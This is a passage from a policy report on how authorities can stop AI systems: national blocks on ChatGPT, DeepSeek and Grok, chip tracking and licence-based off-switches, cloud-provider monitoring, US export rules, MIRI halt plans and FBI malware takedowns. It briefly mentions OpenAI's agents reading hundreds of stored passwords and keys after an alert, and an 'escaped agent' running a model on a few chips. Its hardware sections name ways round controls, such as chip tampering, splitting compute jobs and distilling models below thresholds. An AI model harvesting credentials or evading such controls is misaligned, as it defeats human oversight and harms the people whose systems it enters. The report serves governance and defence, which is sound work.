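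In Britain the main complaint has been that the power would not reach far enough. A minister could use it to close a data centre in Slough, but not to restore access to an American model. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposal but said it "only solves half the problem", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In his view, dependence on foreign technology gives other governments and companies a kill switch over British services. Boost sells a domestic alternative, so he has an interest in saying this. But the chair of the Commons technology committee made a similar point in the June debate, four days after Washington's order had cut British users off from Fable 5.

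## National blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok: owners who comply and owners who refuse

National authorities were stopping AI services three years before the American and British proposals of 2026. They used laws on personal data and online content, which apply to chatbots as they do to other websites. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the same article of law against both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. OpenAI complied in 2023 and withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. In 2025 the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them, and their website stayed open.

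### ChatGPT's four weeks offline

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. The Garante learned of the bug from press reports, according to its later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante privacy, 2024). The Garante could see other problems without access to OpenAI's systems. The service was meant for people over 13 but did not check anyone's age, and it sometimes made false statements about real people. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training models on it.

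Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president signed an emergency order, which the board ratified on 8 April. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. OpenAI also offered to cooperate, according to IRIS Legal Observations. Business Standard reported that the company refunded March subscriptions.

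A developer who blogs as ndurner found that OpenAI had blocked only the ChatGPT product in Italy, by location, and that software using its API still worked. Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, also kept running, according to a user's post in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

People also looked for ways around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and use of Tor, an anonymity network, rose significantly. It also reported that software releases by Italian developers with a listed employer fell by about half for two working days. That result is not robust, because the paper's broader measures of output showed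 no significant fall. The follow-up by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no significant overall effect in the first days of the block.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of the block's effect. It compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks and found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4%. There should have been little loss if everyone had easily got around the block, so a block that the owner itself enforces can work reasonably well even when the workarounds are well known.

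### The terms of return

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, and its executives met the regulator's board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The Garante would lift the ban if OpenAI met seven of them by 30 April. These seven included a public explanation of how OpenAI used personal data for training, ways for people to object and to have false information corrected or deleted, and an age check at login.

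ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). OpenAI told the Garante the same day that it had met all seven conditions. Some of the changes were modest. The age check accepted whatever date of birth the user typed, which the order allowed, and OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people.

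OpenAI handled the other two conditions, which fell due after the service was restored, less well. One required it to run an information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante. OpenAI counted a newspaper interview with its technology chief, advertisements in two newspapers and a page on its own website as the campaign. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had agreed none of this with it. The other condition required a plan for verifying users' ages, with the work to start by 30 September. OpenAI submitted a list of options in May and named a supplier on 29 September.

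The Garante had reserved the right to act again if OpenAI fell short, but it did not reimpose the ban. It had lost its strongest leverage once ChatGPT was available in Italy again. An authority that restores a service in stages should therefore include its most important requirements in the conditions for the first stage.

### The fine that disappeared

In November 2024, 19 months after the ban, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found several breaches, including OpenAI's failure to run the first campaign. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, then annulled the whole decision a year later (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

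The court held that the Garante was the wrong authority to punish OpenAI, and did not decide whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that establishment is. OpenAI had none when the case began, so any national authority could act against it. But the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought formal charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete by then. The court ruled that the entire case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision.

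That is a reasonable way to avoid two authorities judging one company, but it also lets a company change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no further step in the case.

The judgment did not affect the 2023 ban. The court also noted that a national authority can still take provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people's rights, even if another country's authority leads. The Garante could therefore probably still order a short emergency stop. The emergency order, which took ten days, achieved far more than the fine.

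### DeepSeek's refusal

DeepSeek released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025, and it quickly became the most downloaded free app in the United States. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The Garante announced the questions in Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), citing a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy.

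The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), again relied on Article 58(2)(f), but this time it called the limit "definitive" and set no conditions for a return.

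The evidence was again mostly public. Staff found that the app was no longer in the Apple and Google stores, but the website still opened and existing users could log in. According to the privacy policy, which was only in English, DeepSeek stored data in China. The policy did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. The order dates the policy to December 2025, ten months after the order itself, presumably a mistake made in haste.

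DeepSeek had an arguable case that the GDPR did not apply to it. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU, but merely having a website that is accessible there is not enough. DeepSeek had no Italian office, advertising or Italian-language terms, but it had put its app in the Italian app stores and let Italians register. The Garante was probably right that DeepSeek offered its service to Italians, but it called this beyond question without explaining why.

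| | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the order | 10 days after the data leak | 2 days after the first questions |
| Website | Blocked in Italy by OpenAI | Still open, with some limits on new registrations |
| Phone app | None existed yet | Withdrawn from Italian stores by DeepSeek; installed copies still worked |
| API | Kept working | No known block |
| Return | After 4 weeks, once OpenAI reported meeting seven conditions | No conditions offered |
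| Fine | €15 million, annulled | None known |

Italians who had already downloaded the app said it still worked, according to CADE Project's *Italy blocks DeepSeek chatbot over privacy concerns*. It is unclear whether the Garante caused the app's withdrawal. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, said at the time that he could not tell, ThePrint reported. The order threatened fines and criminal penalties, but DeepSeek had no staff or property in Italy for the authorities to pursue.

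Another Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator AGCM, later had more success with DeepSeek. It opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek did not answer the first letter, so AGCM published the notice in its official bulletin in June. By September DeepSeek had hired Italian lawyers, attended a hearing and proposed remedies. In its *Formulario impegni* (2025), DeepSeek promised warnings in Italian and a full translation of its terms of use, and AGCM accepted a final version in December. AGCM wanted better information for Italian users, which is much easier for a company to accept than losing those users.

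The Garante had ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, but a second Italian authority was now supervising how the company served them. DeepSeek also promised to show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian internet address. If it can recognise Italian users for that purpose, it can also block them, as OpenAI did. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service, says that DeepSeek was reinstated after making data protection commitments, but AGCM's account of the service mentions no such step.

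### Acting through other companies

An authority that cannot make the owner obey can turn to the businesses that connect the owner with its users. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country, which stops most new downloads there. Removal usually doesn't affect installed copies or the website, and some people still download the app with a store account from another country.

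In May 2025 the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal requirements for such transfers. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. A platform must examine such a notice and decide on it, but need not agree with it. In August the app was still available, and Google said it did not intend to remove it, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

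Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* argues that this method makes Apple and Google judges of complex data protection disputes, and could make an app illegal in one country and acceptable in the next. The objection is fair where a regulator has only stated its opinion. It would be weaker if the regulator first issued a binding decision that the company could challenge in court, since the stores would then only be carrying out that decision.

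Internet providers can also block the website. The simplest method is to change the directory that translates the site's name into a numerical address, so that the name no longer leads to the site. Users can get round this by choosing another directory service. Providers can also refuse to carry traffic to the address, which is harder to avoid without a VPN but may cut off unrelated services that share the address. In October 2024 Italy's blocking system for pirated football broadcasts disabled part of Google Drive by mistake. The Garante addressed its DeepSeek order only to the two companies and did not require internet providers to act.

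A government can also tell banks and card companies not to process payments to a service, as some do with unlicensed gambling sites. Customers may then pay through an intermediary or a foreign account. A payment block would have achieved nothing against DeepSeek's chatbot, because the chatbot is free, but it would hurt a company that relies on subscriptions.

Bans on government devices are the easiest to enforce, because the state owns the devices. In February 2025, Australia told its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Administrators can delete an app, prevent its reinstallation and block the website on the office network. Officials can still use the service on their own phones, and the ban does not apply to the rest of the population. It protects government information well enough, but it should not count as stopping an AI system.

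### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

The blocks on Grok show what a network block can do when the owner wants to keep its users. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. Around New Year 2026, people were using it to undress women and children in real photographs and posting the results on X. As in the Italian cases, the evidence was public.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January asking for effective safeguards. The regulator considered their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting abuse. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day under a 2020 rule that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia blocked it on 11 January.

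Neither country blocked X, so users could still reach Grok's account there. Malaysia's block worked mainly through DNS, the directory of site names, and people could avoid it by using a VPN or changing a setting. The block was a weak way to stop the images, especially since most of Grok's users lived elsewhere.

X made a larger concession on 14 January, when it said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, and would block the creation of such images where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had confirmed new safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it was taking, but warned that it would block Grok again if the violations resumed.

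The two blocks probably helped, but they were not the only cause. Britain's media regulator had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Both could threaten penalties in much larger markets. The blocks may have mattered most as a signal that other countries could follow.

The concessions only partly worked. In mid-January, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The sample is small and is not direct evidence about Malaysia or Indonesia, where X may have applied stricter limits. Still, the results show why a government should test the new safeguards itself before it restores access, rather than rely on a letter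 from the company.

### Models that nobody can recall

All these measures apply to a service, but DeepSeek also publishes its models. It released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before the Garante's order, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud platform by 29 January. If DeepSeek had obeyed the Garante completely, or gone out of business, copies held by others would still have worked.

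Neither DeepSeek nor a withdrawal order under the EU's AI Act could have retrieved the downloaded copies. A downloaded model can run without contacting its maker, the licence gives DeepSeek no right to demand the files back, and the company does not know who has them.

This was not entirely bad for the Garante, which had complained about the handling of personal data. An Italian company that runs R1 on its own servers need not send any data to China. But the same independence is a problem when the danger comes from what the model can do.

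By late 2026 that danger is real. The UK AI Security Institute found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. If that gap still holds, the best open models can now do roughly what the best closed models could do between May and August. They could probably complete The Last Ones, the institute's easier test network, but not yet the harder one, Zero Energy.

An authority can still reach some of the people and companies that distribute or run the model. It can ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to take the model down, which makes it harder to find but doesn't remove earlier downloads or copies on other sites. It can order a company that sells a service based on the model to stop, since that company has an address, customers and usually a bank account. It can regulate businesses that use the model, as the Garante could if an Italian bank ran R1 on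 its customers' data. Because the largest models need several expensive chips to run at a useful speed, many users rent machines from a cloud provider, which can cut them off.

These measures work best against people who would probably have obeyed the law anyway. A business will usually drop a forbidden model because it risks losing too much by keeping it. A criminal group with its own hardware can keep using the model, and may have removed its safeguards by further training. An authority that wants to keep a dangerous model from such a group therefore has to test it before the owner publishes the weights.

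## Control through chips, cloud providers and data centres

Every owner described so far, even a criminal group running a downloaded model, needs chips, electricity and somewhere to keep the machines. An authority that can find the hardware, or influence its suppliers, may therefore be able to stop a system without the owner's help.

Computing power (compute) is easier to control than algorithms or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 methods of control and gives three reasons: outsiders can detect the power use of a large training run, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and engineers can count the operations a chip performs. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production of the best ones. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

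### Why training is easier to find than inference

Regulators often measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Take, for example, a run ten times that size that lasts 90 days (7,776,000 seconds).

Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data. The number of chips needed is then:

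10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, enough for a sizeable town. A developer willing to wait 180 days would need half as many chips. The same assumptions give these figures for smaller jobs:

| Job | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
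| Training with 10^25 operations in 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| Training with 10^24 operations in 90 days | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| Running one copy of a finished model on an eight-chip server | 8 | 11 kilowatts |

Running one copy of a finished model may take a single server, or a few for the largest models. A server draws eleven kilowatts, little more than an electric shower, so it could sit in an office without attracting attention. A company serving millions of customers needs far more machines and is easy to find, but a thief or an escaped agent can start with one copy.

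An overseer that watches large sites may therefore notice someone building a new model, but it will miss many copies of an existing one. Barnett and colleagues conclude that if a dangerous model already exists, governments have to restrict inference, and controls on training matter less.

Large training runs may also become harder to spot. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across continents, over ordinary internet connections. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only every 38 minutes. Nobody has shown that this works for the most advanced models. If it did, a developer could divide the 32,000 chips among 32 sites, each drawing 1.4 megawatts and looking like any other small data centre.

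### Tracking, inspection and shutdown

Barnett and colleagues propose several ways to find and control AI hardware, and they grade the readiness of each from high (no technical hurdle) to low (no working prototype).

| Measure | What it requires | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Track shipments | Records from manufacturers and distributors, including past sales | High |
| Have chips report their location | Secure features inside each chip | Low |
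| Concentrate chips in declared data centres | A small number of secure, registered sites | Medium |
| Inspect data centres periodically | Access to the buildings and people to count the chips | High |
| Watch data centres continuously | Resident inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras | High |
| Control use at the data centre | Off switches, limits on connections between chips, or outside measurements that show the type of work | High |
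| Control use inside the chip | New hardware features | Low |
| Control use through software | Tools that analyse or restrict the code customers run | Low |

A government can start with the measures that need only people, records and cameras. It would still need the legal right to enter data centres and order a shutdown, which the British data-centre amendment was meant to provide. For chips whose location it doesn't know, it would have to rely on the least mature technology in the table.

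Inspectors can estimate how much computing a site could do by counting its chips, but they learn much less about what the chips are being used for. Monitoring electricity use may not identify the work either, because training an AI model and simulating the climate can use similar amounts. Ansari found no published estimate of how often inspectors relying on power monitoring alone would mistake other work for AI training.

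### Legislation on chip location

Smuggling has given the US Congress a more immediate reason to track chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says large-scale smuggling undermines American export controls and calls location checks a key proposal for enforcing them.

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random challenge, the chip signs the challenge with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, since the signal travels both ways. That rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, and would have to extract the chip's key to have a device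 somewhere else answer for it.

Ansari thinks a software version of this method is achievable in the near term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers. This conflicts less than it seems to with Barnett and colleagues' low rating, which is for location tracking built into secure hardware. Ansari also thinks the hardware version needs more research.

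The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exported chips traceable. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on these chips. The department could choose location signals, on-site audits or another method. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. Her criticism is sound, because a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can return the chips in time.

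The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the remaining dispute is about cost and willingness.

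On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century. The bill was likely to become law. It would help the government find diverted chips but give it no way to turn them off.

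### A chip that stops by default

Nobody can reliably send a stop command to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gets round this by designing a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data left or right. Permission would work like this:

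1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its job.
2. Each block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser uses a secret digital key to sign a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. The public key can verify a signature but cannot create one.
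5. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations fail until a new licence arrives.

The authority can therefore stop the chip by not renewing its licence. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie imagines a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that receive two licences a day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences (the paper gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new number matches any of those already used is about one in 10^26.

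Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Stopping a chip by letting its licence expire can be slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not disable legitimate users' chips. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys within hours of an alert, long before such a licence would have expired. Shorter licences would allow a faster stop but make every data centre more dependent on its connection to the authoriser. The design is therefore better suited to stopping stolen chips and long training runs than an attack in progress.

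*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could keep running at reduced capacity after expiry instead of shutting down completely. One scheme in Ansari's review would cut them to 1% of normal performance, which might leave enough computing power to save work and hand over essential services.

### Tampering and chips already sold

An owner with physical control of a chip can attack it in ways that a remote user cannot. The owner might disturb the voltage while a block checks a licence, edit the circuits with an ion beam, or rewrite a program to avoid the parts of the chip that the blocks control. Petrie's main defence is to put many blocks on each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them, on every chip, without damaging the working circuits next to them.

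Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against voltage attacks and against measurements that reveal secret keys. The second concern mostly does not apply to Petrie's main design, which stores no secret keys on the chip. Protection against voltage attacks would take up space, but even blocks ten times larger would use only about 5% of an H100's transistors. The bigger problem is that nobody has built the design and tested it against a determined attacker.

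Perfect security may be unnecessary. Ansari argues that tampering should cost companies and criminals more than compliance, and that tampering by a government should leave traces inspectors can find. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips. That would hinder a large training run, but a group that wants to run one copy of a stolen model needs to unlock only about eight chips. The off-switch therefore has much the same weakness as power monitoring.

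Controls built into chips would not affect chips that lack them. Ansari cites an estimate that these controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will operate for years with few or no such controls.

Changing a chip's firmware, the basic software stored on it, could be quicker. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggested that existing chips such as the H100 might support licensing within a year. Firmware-based licensing would be vulnerable to physical attack, and someone would have to install it. Companies that want to keep buying chips might agree to do so, but smugglers would have no reason to.

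### Who would hold the keys?

Whoever can sign licences decides which chips may run. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, therefore locates governing authority in the signing key. Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key.

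Sharing a key among governments does not necessarily prevent abuse. The chips stop working without a signed licence, so if every government has to sign each one, any government can shut down all the chips by refusing. A majority rule removes that veto but lets most of the group cut off the rest. This differs from nuclear launch controls, which require several people to agree before anything dangerous happens, because here governments must agree just to keep ordinary services running.

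Ansari rates shared control as speculative. Designers have not settled how to choose the signatories or what happens if one does not answer. Countries that import chips may also reject any arrangement that lets foreign officials disable those chips. British companies have already lost a model because of Washington's June order. A switch inside the chip would extend that risk to the open-weight models that some companies installed on their own servers to protect themselves from another sudden order.

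### What a cloud provider can see and stop

Cloud providers can already cut off access to the machines they rent out. They can suspend an account, limit the number of chips a customer uses or refuse to host a model. None of this requires the developer's agreement, although contracts and local law may restrict when providers can do it.

Providers' billing and maintenance records also show how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network traffic they use. A provider could warn an authority when a customer approaches a set number of chip-hours. The 10^26 run in the example would take about 69 million chip-hours.

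Software can use such records to recognise AI training. Ansari reports that classifiers identified it with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If a provider checked 1,000 jobs, ten of which were AI training, software that was right 95% of the time for both kinds of job would find nine or ten of the training runs but wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. It might do worse when customers disguise their work, but nobody has systematically tested this.

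These records do not show what a model is learning. According to Ansari, a provider cannot yet check a workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data. Doing so would expose trade secrets and personal information, so customers could reasonably object. A provider can tell that someone has used 3,000 chips for two months, but usually not whether the resulting model can attack a power grid.

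Customers can also divide their work among providers. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden this by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers could find the pattern only if they shared records and knew who their customers really were, since one company can rent through several others. Developers that own their data centres avoid oversight by cloud providers altogether.

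A badly chosen threshold can miss large projects even when nobody is hiding anything. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations a second. The 32,000 chips in the example have a combined rated speed of 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second, about a third of that, so the cluster rule alone would have missed a training run of 10^26 operations.

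Commercial ties may discourage a cloud provider from acting. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and might hesitate to cut the company off, although Amazon did warn officials about Fable 5. Lack of information is probably a more common obstacle. Modal, the cloud platform that OpenAI's agents used, faced this problem in July.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The US government now expects foreign data centres to do some of this checking. American rules barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but the companies appeared free to rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

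Since 19 November 2026, BIS, the export-control bureau, has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

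Under the assumptions used earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and just over a year to perform 10^25. The limit therefore covers far more than the largest training runs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low and says the previous administration's rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence. A low limit suits the aim of denying computing power to Chinese companies generally, but it would be a poor way to identify the most dangerous projects.

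The rule covers chips already in use as well as new exports. If a data centre switches to restricted customers, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that centres already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule counts data centres that share work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's job among buildings.

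Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a centre will not answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before proceeding. A customer that hides its ownership could still pass this check.

The rule also depends partly on how customers use the chips. For example, it exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence may be necessary when a permitted customer trains or supplies models for a restricted company. A provider that knows only how many chips a customer has rented cannot reliably tell whether either provision applies.

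BIS cannot switch off a data centre in Malaysia. Its main leverage is that the operator will want more American chips and risks future export restrictions if it ignores the rule. This threat is strong as long as no other supplier offers equally good chips.

The legal basis is less secure. The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, and Congress has not passed the remote-access bill that BIS backed. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited some of this business. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies, but WilmerHale describes the position on rented computing power as unsettled until November. The rule has much the same weakness as the June order against Anthropic, and a court may eventually have to decide whether renting out computing power counts as an export.

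BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports every month what it shipped, how much and to whom. For those shipments, the reports will give BIS something close to the chip register that researchers have proposed.

### Powerful models that need less compute

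All these thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous models take an unusual amount of computing power to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, questioned this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

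In its November findings, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's faster progress, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A regulator monitoring only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold above which the EU automatically presumes that a model poses systemic risk, from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's figures, this would have removed most of the year's Claude models from the presumption. The American kill-switch bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. If a chip-hour costs $2, then under the earlier assumptions $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. Some leading models could fall below that limit unless regulators also count the experiments that led to them.

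Developers can also exploit thresholds based on training computing power. A company could train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Further training of an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the original computing power, but may add dangerous skills. A model can also do better on hard problems if its owner gives it more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count.

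Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds, but at 10^24 they would be looking for 320 chips and would scrutinise many harmless university and business projects. They could instead count all the computing power a company uses for research, since efficient methods may take many experiments to develop. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports this approach. Counting research compute would help regulators choose which companies to examine, but they would still have to test the models' capabilities.

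### MIRI's plans for an international halt

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They outline two plans for doing so.

The Last-minute Wake-up plan assumes that leaders act only after AI has done serious harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then set up a global system to monitor AI hardware. The system would strictly limit training and permit other work only if inspectors could verify it. If dangerous models already existed, it might also restrict further training and inference. The plan would also ban some research and the release of the most capable models.

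Rival states would need ways to check one another. They could use manufacturers' records to trace chips and require owners to move them into declared data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and monitor their use, while intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find hidden sites.

Checking a training run without seeing the whole model is harder. In one proposal that Ansari reviews, the chips would regularly save snapshots of the model's weights and record a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. This method still needs research, as do most others that Ansari considers best suited to a treaty, with building inspections the main exception.

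MIRI's other plan would stop the production of advanced AI chips. This is easier to verify because a rival only has to confirm that a factory has closed, which it can do with satellite images and electricity records. But existing chips would keep working. Barnett and colleagues think an early moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. According to Kaplan's figures, however, companies already have enough chips to train models that advance the frontier, which makes such a long delay less likely.

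Both plans would give governments a great deal of power. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that waiting would eventually require more invasive controls, if control was still possible. Their argument is persuasive for inspecting a few hundred large data centres, but much weaker for some of their other options, such as tracking where leading researchers work and monitoring their computers. Better algorithms would make such invasive controls harder to avoid, because training would need fewer chips and a halt would depend more on controlling what researchers discover and share.

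Ansari also warns that officials could misuse chip registers, that established companies could use licensing to keep out competitors, and that countries with little hardware would have little say. A remote off-switch would increase these risks because its holder could act anywhere at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many of these proposals take as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the host governments' consent and cannot switch them off. A similar agency for AI would be slower in an emergency than the holder of a remote off-switch, but more countries might be willing to let it in.

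## Removing software without the owner's consent: malware operations and emergency plans

Police can already stop programs on private computers without special chips or the owners' permission. Since 2021 the FBI has used court orders to remove or disable malware on thousands of private machines, usually telling the owners afterwards. These operations are the closest precedent for removing an AI system that has spread to other people's computers.

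### One warrant for many computers

The FBI relies on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before December 2016, a magistrate judge could generally authorise searches only in the judge's own district. Investigators might have needed dozens of warrants to search infected computers across the country's 94 federal districts. Under the amended rule, one judge can authorise remote searches in other districts if the case involves criminal damage to computers in five or more districts.

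Under the law, hackers damage a computer by impairing the integrity or availability of its data or programs, even if the owner notices nothing. The malware (hostile software) then counts as a tool of their crime, so the FBI may seize it even from an innocent owner's computer. Rule 41 mentions seizing and copying information but not deleting it, so the government presents deletion as part of the seizure.

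Officers must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant. A judge can delay this notice, usually for up to 30 days, if an early warning might lead suspects to destroy evidence or otherwise endanger the investigation.

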